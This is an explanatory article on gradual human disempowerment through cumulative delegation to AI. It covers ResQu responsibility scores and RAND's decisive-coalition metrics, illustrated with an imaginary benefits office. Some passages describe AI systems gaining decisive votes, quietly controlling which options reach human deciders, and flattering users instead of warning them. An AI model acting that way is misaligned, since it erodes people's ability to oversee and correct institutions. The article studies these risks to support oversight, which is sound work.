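# Technical research against the gradual loss of human oversight through delegation to AI

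## How delegation to AI can add up to a loss of human control

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small acts of delegation to AI, without a sudden AI takeover. For example, a bank lets AI approve loans, a ministry lets it draft regulations, and a newspaper lets it pick the front page, each usually for a good reason. Cumulative delegation means all these handovers taken together. The worry is that they can leave people with little say even if every system does what its owner asked.

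Most technical work on AI safety instead aims at single-system alignment, which means making one AI system do what its developers or users intend. A well-aligned loan system, for example, approves the loans that its bank wants to approve. But if every bank in a country runs such a system, no test of a single system can show whether anyone can still change how credit works there. Keeping that possible requires aggregate oversight, which is the ability to see and correct what many AI systems do together, across firms and agencies.

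The standard statement of the problem is *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They had made the argument at greater length in an essay, *Gradual Disempowerment*, in January 2025. Parts of the argument are older. *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a society that gets better at pursuing whatever it can measure, until people can no longer steer it towards what they care about. *TASRA* (2023), by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, sorts large-scale AI risks by who is accountable for them, and includes harms that many separate developers cause together and for which none of them is accountable.

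### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours acknowledges wars and pollution in its introduction to the problem, *Gradual disempowerment*, and claims only that on balance people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived.

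People have influence over firms and governments partly through explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because these institutions depend on them. A firm cannot run without workers, and a government cannot run without taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. This dependence has also worked as a safety mechanism, though nobody designed it as one. If a government treats people badly enough, they stop paying taxes, working or obeying, and the government has to give way.

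AI can remove institutions' dependence on people while leaving the explicit controls in place. Elections still take place and shops still compete for customers, but the state can raise its revenue from automated firms and staff its offices with software. Governments in rentier states are already in a similar position, because they live on oil or other resource income and so have less need of a productive, cooperative population. On this account, advanced AI could put many more governments in that position.

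Two further claims strengthen the argument. First, AI systems may pursue an institution's existing goals more thoroughly than human staff did, which would widen any gap between those goals and the public's interests. For example, a media company that sells attention would sell more of it. Second, the economy, culture and the state affect each other. Wealth buys political influence and shapes what people read, and what people read alters how they vote and spend. A loss of human influence in one can therefore lead to losses in the other two.

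80,000 Hours sketches a scenario in which the first adopters of AI do not feel disempowered. A trading firm with AI systems beats its rivals, a politician with AI advisers wins an election, and competitors copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price drops because the systems had the better strategy. Officials discover that they do not understand the software behind a public service well enough to change it. The early stages may not involve autonomous systems, because people working alone will probably lose out first to people working with AI assistants, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out.

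### A benefits office

An imaginary benefits office decides 10,000 claims a week. It starts with 100 officials who each work 40 hours a week, so each claim gets 24 minutes of an official's time. The office then adopts AI in three steps.

| Arrangement | What the AI system does | What officials do | Officials | Official time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Nothing | Read the file, decide, write the letter | 100 | 24 minutes |
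| AI drafts | Summarises the file and writes the letter | Read and decide | 50 | 12 minutes |
| AI recommends | Also proposes to grant or refuse | Confirm or change the proposal | 10 | 2.4 minutes |
| AI decides unless a human objects | Decides; the decision takes effect after two days | Look at some files and object where they see fit | 2 | 29 seconds |

Every step is easy to defend. Suppose the office's quality checks found 600 wrong decisions a week at the start and 400 at the end. Claimants now hear back in days, and the payroll is a fiftieth of what it was. The software applies the benefit rules as the office wrote them, and an official has the power to stop any decision before it takes effect.

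But two officials working a combined 80 hours a week can properly read only 200 claims, at 24 minutes each. The other 9,800 take effect without any human judgement, even though the officials still have the right to decide them. The previous arrangement was already unreliable, because each official confirmed 1,000 proposals a week, and people who confirm that many tend to stop reading them.

The error count does not measure what the office has lost. Before, if a minister had issued a rule that unfairly cut off some claimants, a hundred people would have had to carry it out, and some of them would have complained, stalled or phoned a journalist. Now there are two, and they see one file in fifty. The 98 who left took with them the knowledge of how to decide a claim. A later minister who wanted people to decide claims again would have to hire and train 98 of them and accept 200 more mistakes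 a week, and it is hard to imagine a minister doing that.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They stress that it depends on who is in control and at what level, and that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it. By this definition, the office as an organisation has more control than before over paying the right people on time, but the officials have much less. The public's control depends on whether anyone can still give the office a different goal and see it carried out.

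Delegation becomes disempowerment only when people can't undo it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists "accumulated delegation" among the possible routes to permanent disempowerment, which it says requires both that people have lost their influence and that they have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Automating a single benefits office doesn't meet the second condition, because a determined government could rebuild the office with staff from other agencies. That option disappears once the tax authority, the housing agency and the lower courts have all made the same three moves, colleges have stopped training caseworkers, and claimants leave their own appeals to AI assistants. Each of these institutions could have reversed course while the others still had people, but now none has staff to lend.

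### Would aligned assistants be enough?

A serious objection is that if single-system alignment works, people will have AI systems that honestly serve them, and can ask those systems where things are heading. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised this in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong. He expects shareholders, board members and officials to hold on to their power out of ordinary self-interest, without large-scale coordination. If an AI adviser warns them that an arrangement will leave them with no say, they have reason enough to choose a different arrangement.

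In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, applies the objection to the economy, culture and the state. He grants that human wages disappear but argues that humans still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than half. People with money then decide which culture sells. He doesn't see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose power by competing with each other while truthful AI assistants warned them of the outcome. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

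Davidson concedes that the owners he describes are "a small fraction of humans" and that the same pressures could take away everyone else's influence. It may matter little to someone claiming benefits whether forty shareholders control the rules or nobody does.

David Duvenaud, a co-author of the essay, replied to Greenblatt that the objection was a good one and that the outcome depends on how hard it is to coordinate. If avoiding a race is easy, people with good advisers will avoid it. If it is hard, they may "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". The benefits office shows how that could happen. The minister's assistant accurately reports that the ministry can no longer run its own claims system. The minister believes it but does nothing because of the cost of 98 salaries, the worse error rate and next year's election.

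A simple model from the same exchange illustrates the pressure. Two teams of humans and AI systems compete, and only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to maximise the team's power. Team B tells its AI to do the same, but only in ways that are sure to keep the humans in charge. Team A wins, and its humans may no longer be in charge. This result depends largely on the survival rule, which makes even a slight loss of power from keeping humans in charge fatal. Real firms and governments can survive for decades while slightly weaker than their rivals. The model therefore shows the direction of the pressure but not its strength, which Greenblatt and Duvenaud disagree about. Greenblatt also sees no harm in handing over decisions as such, as long as humans get to spend the proceeds.

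Kulveit's own reply, posted under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes the idea that owning property or holding office will keep giving people real power. Property rights hold because a state enforces them, so an owner with no other source of influence depends entirely on that state. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for medieval kings, who could spend the money themselves. It still collects in the King's name, but he has almost no say in it. Kulveit expects AI systems inside an institution to serve the institution, regardless of who nominally leads it. He also denies that consumer spending keeps culture in check, because culture largely shapes what consumers want.

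Another commenter raised a fair objection to the royal example, pointing out that Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later English monarchs gave up power with those precedents in mind. That looks more like a takeover than gradual disempowerment.

The reply about mutual reinforcement is harder to dismiss, because Davidson's case for each domain depends on another. He argues that culture is safe because humans have the money, and that the money is safe because the state protects property and taxes machines. If all three weaken together, none can protect the others. Davidson answered that, given that the three start out good, he could not see why they would not equally reinforce each other in staying good. The exchange ends there because neither side has measured how strong these links are.

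Davidson also made the best case he could against his own objection, and found it more convincing than he had expected. Customers may prefer assistants that flatter them, companies may stop offering candid ones because candour makes the companies look bad, and governments may want systems that justify what they already plan to do. AI systems would then never give the warning that his objection relies on, even though developers knew how to build ones that would. He still thinks this is unlikely to go very far, because AI systems have to be truthful where users can check them, and that truthfulness may carry over to what users cannot check.

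On balance, the objection substantially weakens the claim that all humans would lose their influence, but it has much less force against the claim that most people would. Some critics go further and doubt that the gradual scenarios are coherent at all. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for example, criticizes the mechanisms these scenarios assume.

### Four kinds of remedy and four questions

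Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy. The first is to measure how much influence humans and AI systems have in the economy, culture and politics, and to agree on warning signs in advance. The second is to limit AI influence through rules that require human oversight, progressive taxes on revenue from AI, and social norms in favour of human agency. The third is to strengthen human influence with more robust democratic procedures, AI systems that people can understand, and AI delegates that speak, vote or bargain for one person well enough to compete. The fourth, and by far the vaguest, is system-wide alignment, which is research into how people, institutions and AI systems as a whole could go on serving human values.

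They regard the limits as mostly stopgaps. Anyone who observes a limit gives something up, and they give up more as the AI systems improve. The other three therefore matter more, and most of the technical research is on them.

The proposals differ so much in kind that it helps to put the same questions to each:

1. What does it measure or change?
2. Does it add up across many systems, or does it work on one at a time?
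3. Would it survive competition from those who skip it?
4. What evidence supports it?

Suppose a law requires an official at the benefits office to read every refusal in full. If 3,000 of the 10,000 weekly claims are refused, that takes 1,200 hours a week, or 30 officials. A person would then read 30 per cent of the decisions, the ones that hurt claimants most. But the law would not by itself address the combined effect of decisions at different agencies. If the housing agency's software also turned a claimant down, the law would not help with that refusal, and nobody would see the two refusals together. The safeguard would last only as long as the law, which could come under pressure because every year a contractor could offer to run the office with two officials instead of 30. To judge whether the safeguard worked, the office would need to know how often reading a file changed the decision,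 not just how many files were read.

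## Measuring how much a human reviewer affects one decision: the ResQu model

In the third arrangement at the benefits office, ten officials each confirm 1,000 proposals a week. Each can change any proposal, but that doesn't establish how much they affect the outcomes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a score for this effect, from 0, when the automation determines every outcome, to 1, when the automation makes no difference to the outcome.

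Douer and Meyer borrow a distinction from law and philosophy. Role responsibility covers the duties someone must answer for, while causal responsibility is what the person actually contributed to the outcome. An official assigned to decide 1,000 claims has role responsibility for all of them, but if she confirms whatever appears on the screen, her causal responsibility is close to zero. Douer and Meyer give three reasons why someone with role responsibility may have little causal responsibility. She may lack the authority to act, or may have it but find the system too opaque to use that authority well. Or she may have both authority and understanding but rarely change the result, because the automation is usually right or because chance affects the outcome more than she does. In all three cases she can still be blamed. Laypeople draw a similar distinction. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility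 of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions, participants assigned more of the task and the authority to humans than to AI systems, but assigned the two about equal causal responsibility and blame.

An older measure of causal responsibility, which the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern published in 2004, depends on how close a person's action was to being decisive. The person's responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to what other people did, that would make the action decisive. If a panel of three grants an appeal by two votes to one, each vote in the majority is already decisive, so those two members each score 1. If the vote is three to nothing, one other member would have to switch before any member's vote became decisive, so each scores 1/2.

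This measure works badly for the benefits office. An official who clicks "confirm" is always pivotal because a different click would have changed the decision, so she scores 1 on every file, including those she never opened. Douer and Meyer object that the measure is deterministic and applies to one known set of past actions. A designer wants to know what a person will contribute on average over many future cases that nobody can predict exactly.

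### From entropy to a score

Their answer uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Entropy is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes, on average, to find out how something turned out. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. If an office grants 99 claims in every 100, there is little left to ask about, and the entropy of its decisions is only 0.08 bits. The formula is

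$$H(X) = -\sum_{x} p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Conditional entropy, written H(X/Y) in the paper, is the uncertainty about X that remains once you know Y. The difference H(X) − H(X/Y) is the mutual information, or how much knowing Y tells you about X.

In the ResQu model a human and an automated module each gather information, analyse it and choose an action, and the system then carries out some action Z. For the automation, Y₁ to Yₘ are the data it gathered, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it chose. Human responsibility is

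$$Resp(Z) = \frac{H(Z/Y_1 \ldots Y_m, Y_a, Y_s)}{H(Z)}$$

The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's full contribution is known. The denominator is the total uncertainty about the outcome. Douer and Meyer assume that no noise arises elsewhere in the system, so the remaining uncertainty must come from the human.

Where the automation only makes a recommendation Y and the human has the final word X, the formula shrinks to

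$$Resp(Z) = \frac{H(X/Y)}{H(X)}$$

The top line is now the entropy of recommendation and decision taken together, minus the entropy of the recommendation alone.

Suppose that the office's software recommends granting half of the claims and refusing the other half, and that an official overturns 1 in 100 of its recommendations at random. Her own decisions are also split evenly, so H(X) is one bit. For someone who knows the recommendation, the decision is a 99-to-1 bet, with an entropy of 0.08 bits. Her score is 0.08. If she overturns 5 in 100, it is 0.29. In the last arrangement, where two officials read 200 of the 10,000 files, suppose that they change 20 of them. That is 1 decision in 500, and the score is 0.02. (All figures for the office are illustrative arithmetic and do not come from Douer and Meyer.)

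### A weapon that needs permission

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a simple model of an autonomous weapon system. Each object the weapon detects is either a target or something that resembles one, and an automated module classifies it. A human operator sees the classification and a separate reading, for example an optical one if the module uses radar, and then decides whether to fire. The operator can hold fire when the module classifies an object as a target, or fire when it does not.

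Detection sensitivity, written d′, measures how well each of them tells targets from other objects. It is the number of standard deviations between the average reading for a target and the average reading for anything else. At a d′ of 0, targets are indistinguishable from other objects, and at 3 they are rarely confused. In the main calculation, one object in five is a target, and the operator and the module's designers agree on how bad each kind of mistake is.

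The operator's score rises with her own sensitivity and falls as the module's rises, and there is a general proof of this for the model. The score depends mostly on the ratio of the two sensitivities. If the module is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, her score is below 20 per cent, and at three times it is close to zero. If they are equally sensitive, her score is 40 to 60 per cent when both are accurate and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor, because she has little reason to rely on a poor module.

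The operator's score rises when her values differ from those built into the module. With a module three times as sensitive as she is, she scores less than 10 per cent if both use about the same threshold for calling something a target. If the thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten, a rational operator trusts the module less and scores 40 to 50 per cent. By the same logic, officials who think a wrongful refusal is far worse than a wrongful payment should overrule software that treats the two alike, even if the software assesses files more accurately than they do.

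The paper compares two forms of control. With a human "in the loop", the weapon fires only if the operator approves. With a human "on the loop", it fires unless she objects. The two get the same score because the same information reaches the same person and she makes the same choice. The model leaves out time pressure. For the benefits office, this means that the cut from ten officials to two reduced human influence, while the last step, from confirming proposals to objecting to decisions, would not have reduced it by itself.

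Douer and Meyer conclude that human responsibility is often low even when the human has major functions, and that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They had in mind American and British policy commitments to human judgement over the use of force. Their calculation assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows the module's error rates. The low scores are therefore what such an operator should contribute, and real operators might contribute more or less.

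### What people did in the laboratory

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments with students at Tel Aviv University. The students acted as quality inspectors, accepting or rejecting one item at a time. For each item, they saw a rectangle on a screen, long if the item was probably defective and short if it was probably intact, and a red or green light from a classification system. Four items in ten were defective. A correct answer earned a point, rejecting an intact item lost one, and accepting a defective item lost two.

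The first experiment had 60 participants. The lengths of the long and short rectangles overlapped heavily for half of them (d′ = 1) and only a little for the other half (d′ = 2.3). Everyone completed 100 trials with a weak system, which classified 69 per cent of items correctly, and 100 with a strong one, which classified 87 per cent correctly. The second experiment gave 30 participants the harder rectangles (d′ = 1) and two strong systems. One had a threshold that suited the participants' own payoffs. The other's threshold favoured catching defects so strongly that it also showed red for 65 per cent of the good items.

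For each combination, Douer and Meyer computed the score of an ideal inspector and the score that followed from the participants' recorded choices, and the participants rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Inspector and system | Predicted | Measured | Self-rated (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak inspector, weak system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak inspector, strong system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong inspector, weak system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
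| Strong inspector, strong system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment: weak inspector, strong system, suitable threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: weak inspector, strong system, overcautious threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six rows, the correlation is 0.98 between predicted and measured scores and 0.94 between measured and self-rated scores. The first correlation shows that the model gets the order of the six averages right, but its predictions are less accurate than 0.98 suggests. They range from 12 to 87 per cent, while the measured scores range only from 43 to 85. The errors are largest where a weak human works with a strong system, the case that matters most for delegation to AI. The second experiment reproduced this error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

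The extra involvement did not help. Weak inspectors with the strong system reached a combined sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Douer and Meyer attribute this to people overrating their own ability. The self-ratings also depended more on how good participants thought the system was than on what they had contributed. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, found that the number of actions open to overseers also affected how morally responsible they felt, as well as how accurately and quickly they decided.

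The participants were mostly engineering undergraduates, who did a simple task and learned immediately whether they were right. A benefits official may not learn for months, or ever, that a refusal was wrong.

### The coin-tosser and the official who rightly agrees

Suppose an official at the benefits office decides each claim by tossing a coin. The software's recommendation doesn't help predict her decision, so H(X/Y) equals H(X) and she scores 1, the highest possible score. But she gets half of the decisions wrong, while the software gets 4 per cent wrong. An official who overturns every recommendation scores 0, because the recommendation fully determines her decision.

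But the formula counts all unpredictability on the human side as contribution, whether it comes from judgement or from noise. The official who overturned 1 recommendation in 100 at random scored 0.08. An official who found and corrected the 100 worst mistakes of the week could score the same. She could score even less if the software had marked those files as doubtful, because the full formula treats the software's analysis, among other things, as known.

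The weapon analysis avoids this problem by assuming a rational operator who never decides at random. A score measured from real decisions can't rely on that assumption. If a regulator required every benefits office to score at least 0.29, the easiest way to comply would be for officials to reverse 500 claims a week at random. The score would therefore be easy to game as a legal target, but using it as a diagnostic costs an office very little, and rivals have no reason to skip it.

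In the opposite case, a person agrees with the system because it is right. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an example from an Israeli cheese factory. Sensors on 30 milk containers alert the control room when a container is empty, and the operator then starts an automatic detergent flush. About once a month, a sensor wrongly indicates that a full container is empty, but 99.975 per cent of alerts are correct. Operators estimate that they can correctly judge a container's state from memory nine times in ten.

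Flushing a full container costs about 5,040 shekels, and walking over to check an empty one costs 750 in lost production. Even if the operator believes the container is full when an alert comes, the chance that it is empty is still 99.8 per cent. Obeying the alert therefore has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for checking. The best policy is always to obey, so the alert completely determines the action and the operator's responsibility is zero.

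The researchers told five people at the factory about an imaginary operator who ruined 2,000 litres of milk on a day when the alert was false. The control-room operator thought this imaginary colleague had acted mostly correctly and had little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the imaginary operator fully responsible, and the finance and quality managers broadly agreed with the supervisor. Five people are too few to show a general pattern, but the case shows how the score could protect someone blamed for a machine's error.

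A score of 0 doesn't show whether a reviewer would catch a mistake. Two officials might both confirm every recommendation for a year, though one reads each file and would stop a bad decision, while the other has stopped reading. If the software made no serious mistake that year, both would score 0, and their records would differ only once it did.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) partly addresses both problems. The original score is an average over many cases, so the paper adds two measures that apply to a single event. The first is the human's share of the information behind a decision. It compares three sets of beliefs: what the person should conclude from all the available information, from the system's information alone, and from her own alone. Her share is higher when the first conclusion is closer to the third and further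 from the second. An official whose reading of the file supports exactly the same conclusion as the software's information gets 0.5 on this measure, which is fairer than zero.

The second new measure, how reasonable the action was, is 1 if the person chose the option with the highest expected value and falls towards 0 as her choice gets worse. In the paper's example, a system with d′ = 2 raises an alarm and a person with d′ = 1.5 sees strong evidence against it. The alarm alone implies a 72 per cent chance that something is there, her own reading implies 1 per cent, and together they imply 8 per cent. She dismisses the alarm and turns out to be wrong. Her share of the information was 79 per cent, and her decision still scores 1 for reasonableness because dismissing the alarm had the highest expected value.

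This would identify the reviewer who tosses a coin, because their choices would be reasonable only about half the time. However, both measures require someone to work out afterwards how strong the evidence was at the moment of decision, and to assign a value to each kind of mistake. That may be possible after an accident, but doing it for 10,000 claims a week would mean deciding them all again.

### Rival measures

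A different approach makes the quality of the outcome part of the definition. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, use a structural causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on others. They compare an arrangement a, in which the AI decides when it is confident and otherwise asks a human, with an arrangement a′, in which humans decide everything. The blameworthiness of a is the increase in the probability of a wrong decision φ:

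$$\delta(a,a') = \max\{0,\ P(\phi=1\mid M^{a}) - P(\phi=1\mid M^{a'})\}$$

M is the model under each arrangement, and the result can be discounted for the money saved. An individual error counts as avoidable if humans alone would not have made it, and the blame then goes to the AI and whoever designed the rule for when it passes a case to a human. If humans would have made the error too, the human is responsible only if the AI had passed them the case.

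One test of this method used 5,863 chest X-rays, with a weak neural network as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. The combined system made 158 errors, 73 of which the stand-in alone would have avoided. Of the other 85, the AI had passed only 2 to the stand-in, so the stand-in was responsible for 2 of the 158 errors. No real doctor took part, so the results illustrate the method but provide little evidence about hospitals.

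This measure detects the coin-tosser, because she raises the error rate from 6 to 50 per cent. But the benefits office's AI lowered weekly errors from 600 to 400, so its blameworthiness is zero, and the measure does not reflect the disappearance of 98 officials. For cumulative delegation, this flaw is worse than the coin-toss problem, because people can lose influence while results improve.

Another line of work measures how much one agent's action reduces the actions available to others, mainly in settings such as vehicles sharing a road. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends this measure from individuals to groups. To apply it to benefit claims, someone would first have to define which options a claimant or an official has, because there is no obvious equivalent of one vehicle blocking another's lane.

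### From one stream of decisions to many

ResQu only works if the system is stationary, meaning that the mix of cases and the behaviour of the human and the machine stay the same over time, and ergodic, meaning that one long record is representative of the whole. It also requires the probabilities. These are easy to get in the simple version, because the office only has to log each recommendation next to the final decision. The full version, which includes all of the software's data and analysis, would need far more records.

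Officials who slowly stop reading files violate the first condition. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the score at intervals, and for the benefits office, a monthly score that fell from 0.29 to 0.08 would be a useful warning. A minister's new rule is harder to deal with, because it changes what the software recommends and the formula attributes that change to the automation, although a human made it. The score describes only reviewers, so it doesn't show whether people can still change the office's goal.

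Scores also can't be added together. One score covers a stream of similar decisions, so 10,000 claims at 0.08 still score 0.08. If the benefits office scores 0.08 and a housing agency of the same size scores 0.29, their joint score is the average, 0.18, as long as both split their decisions evenly and operate independently. The average doesn't show when both refuse the same claimant.

When decisions are connected, the formula can rank groups of reviewers in the wrong order. Suppose two offices each have 100 officials, and each official handles one claim a day. In the first office, each official independently overturns the software's decision 1 time in 100. In the second, all the officials follow the software on 99 days out of 100 and overturn every decision together on the remaining day. Each official overturns decisions equally often in both offices, but the first group scores 0.08 as a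 whole and the second 0.0008, because a shared refusal is a single event and contains little information. Yet a minister with an unfair rule could ignore the scattered reversals and would have to deal with the joint one. The formula does not account for whether the officials form a decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle the choice.

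## Measuring who can settle a collective choice: RAND's coalition model

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, starts from decisive coalitions. Mathematician Alvin Moon and policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux ask whether people will keep the capacity to shape outcomes together as AI systems take on more decisions, and they propose numerical measures that would reveal a decline in that capacity.

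RAND's coalition model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is any set of group members. It is decisive if, whenever its members agree, the group's decision matches what they want, regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

Suppose that people refused by the benefits office can appeal to a board of five, which decides by majority. Sixteen coalitions are decisive: ten with three members, five with four, and the full board. Only the ten groups of three are minimal, because a group of four can lose someone and still win. (The board and all the calculations about it are illustrations and do not come from Moon and Boudreaux.)

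The economist Kenneth Arrow made decisive coalitions famous in 1951. He proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one voter is a dictator, meaning a decisive coalition of one. A common proof starts with a large decisive coalition, shows that some smaller part of it must also be decisive, and repeats the step until one person is left. Every step concerns the same fixed rule, so the proof doesn't predict that power will concentrate over time. Moon and Boudreaux study change over time by adding AI systems to the deciding groups, making small alterations and looking at what happens to the coalitions.

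### Three metrics on an appeals board

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The first, the distribution of decisive coalitions, describes which groups can settle a choice, and so how widely that power is spread. On the appeals board it is spread evenly, since each member belongs to six of the ten minimal coalitions. The second, minimal coalition size, is the number of members needed to settle a choice, which is three on this board. The third, composition, is who those members are, and especially how many are human.

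If the board replaces its members with AI systems one at a time, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three members each, but their composition changes.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, the three humans can still decide any appeal if they all agree. With three, the humans can't decide anything unless an AI member joins them, and the AI members can decide everything alone. The average number of humans in a minimal coalition falls by 0.6 with every replacement, so it doesn't show that the third replacement is more serious than the first.

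The voting rule affects when humans lose control. If the board needed four votes out of five, the humans would lose the ability to decide alone at the second replacement, but the AI members would not gain it until the fourth. In between, each side could block the other. A supermajority rule therefore delays when AI systems can act without people, but it also causes more deadlock.

In large groups, the share of all-human coalitions becomes misleading. Suppose AI systems hold ten seats in an assembly of 100 that decides by 51 votes. Only about 1 in 2,100 of its minimal coalitions is all human, but 39 of the 90 humans could dissent and the other 51 could still win every vote. For an assembly like this, it is more informative to count how many humans could dissent before the rest needed an AI member's vote.

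### Fewer people, or more machines

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which AI reduces human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people hold deciding roles. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain deciding power, as on the appeals board. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide.

Disenfranchisement can happen without any change in the composition of coalitions. Suppose software prepares the appeals so well that the board shrinks from five people to three, and later to one. The size of a minimal coalition falls from three to two to one, leaving a single person to decide every appeal. A regulator who tracked only composition would see no change, because every coalition is still entirely human.

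Suppose a minister's unfair rule takes effect in the benefits office once it is applied to more than half of the claims. When 100 officials shared the work equally, the minister needed 51 of them to cooperate, so the smallest coalition that could impose the rule had 52 members. In the last arrangement, the software applies the rule, and the two remaining officials have time to stop it in only 200 of 10,000 cases. The minister needs only whoever updates the software, so the smallest coalition has one or two members.

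This way of counting includes people who have no vote but whose cooperation the minister needs. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of dependence. A researcher who took each coalition's members from an organisation chart would miss it, and the metrics would then describe only the explicit controls, which may be the last to change.

Formal rights can also make people look more powerful than they are. On paper, every claim at the benefits office still has a decisive coalition of one human, even though nobody reads most claims. The ResQu score has the opposite weakness, because it records what reviewers changed but not what they could have changed. An office would learn more from using both, because the coalition count would establish whether anyone can stop a decision and the score would indicate whether people use that power.

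### Many seats, one model

The count of coalitions treats AI members as separate voters, but two of them may run on the same model and so tend to make the same judgements. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few companies and models will probably dominate, so they may in effect make choices that millions of different people used to make.

Suppose the appeals board has three humans and two AI members that always vote alike. The AI members need only one human to agree with them, so the humans can outvote them only by being unanimous. If each human is equally likely to vote either way on a given appeal, the AI members get the result they favour 7 times in 8. On a board of five independent members, each member gets the result they favour 11 times in 16.

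If the board adds a third copy, the model decides every appeal, even though nine of the ten minimal coalitions under the rules still include at least one human.

The same problem can extend across institutions, which matters for aggregate oversight. If the benefits office, the housing agency and the tax authority each have an appeals board with three humans and two copies of that model, each board passes a test for an all-human decisive coalition. But the same model holds the largest block of votes on all three boards, and if it misreads disability law, the mistake would affect the same claimants at each agency. Moon and Boudreaux intend their metrics to allow comparison across domains, but to detect a shared model, a regulator would also have to record which model each AI member runs on.

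### Agenda control

Agenda control is the hardest of the three pathways to see, because it can change the outcome without changing the vote. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux explains, "The AI doesn't cast a vote itself." The AI determines which options people see, and they may never learn what it left out.

Suppose all five members of the appeals board are human, and software prepares the list of remedies. The board could pay all, half or none of a claimant's disputed arrears. Two members rank the options full, half, nothing. Two rank them nothing, half, full. The fifth ranks them half, nothing, full. Half payment beats both full payment and no payment by three votes to two, so a board that considers all three options will pay half. If the software leaves half payment off the list, the fifth member sides with the two who want to pay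 nothing. The claimant then gets nothing, even though all ten minimal coalitions are intact and entirely human.

Control over the order of voting can be enough to settle the choice, even when every option is on the list. Suppose the board votes on two options first, then on the winner against the third. Two members rank the options full payment, half payment, nothing. Two rank them half, nothing, full. The fifth dislikes compromises and ranks them nothing, full, half. By majority vote, full payment beats half, half beats nothing, and nothing beats full. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the result.

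The coalition model can represent this kind of power if the researcher treats drawing up the list of remedies as part of the decision. For a remedy to pass, the software must list it and three board members must vote for it. Each of the ten minimal coalitions then consists of the software and three board members, so none is all human. The software can also block any remedy by leaving it off the list. If every board member has the right to add an option, the software loses this veto and the all-human coalitions return. That right helps only when members can think of the missing option themselves, which gets harder if the software has prepared every case they have ever seen. The same applies to AI mediators that draft the options a group votes on.

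The vote record cannot reveal agenda control, because it contains only the options that reached the vote. One possible test is to have a human clerk list remedies for a sample of appeals without seeing the software's list. If the board chooses differently when it has the clerk's list, the software's selection affects the outcome.

### The end state and whether it is permanent

According to Moon and Boudreaux, their model identifies a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They propose this state as a reference point, so that observers can track how far a society is from it.

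In the interview, Boudreaux describes the end state as one in which AI systems are in control, but the formal wording fits a single human dictator just as well as a single AI system. It also fits a commune that acts only when every member agrees, because the commune's only decisive coalition is the whole membership. Few people would say that members of such a commune have lost their agency, since each of them can veto anything. Social choice theorists call all arrangements of this type oligarchies, whether the group with the power is one person or everyone.

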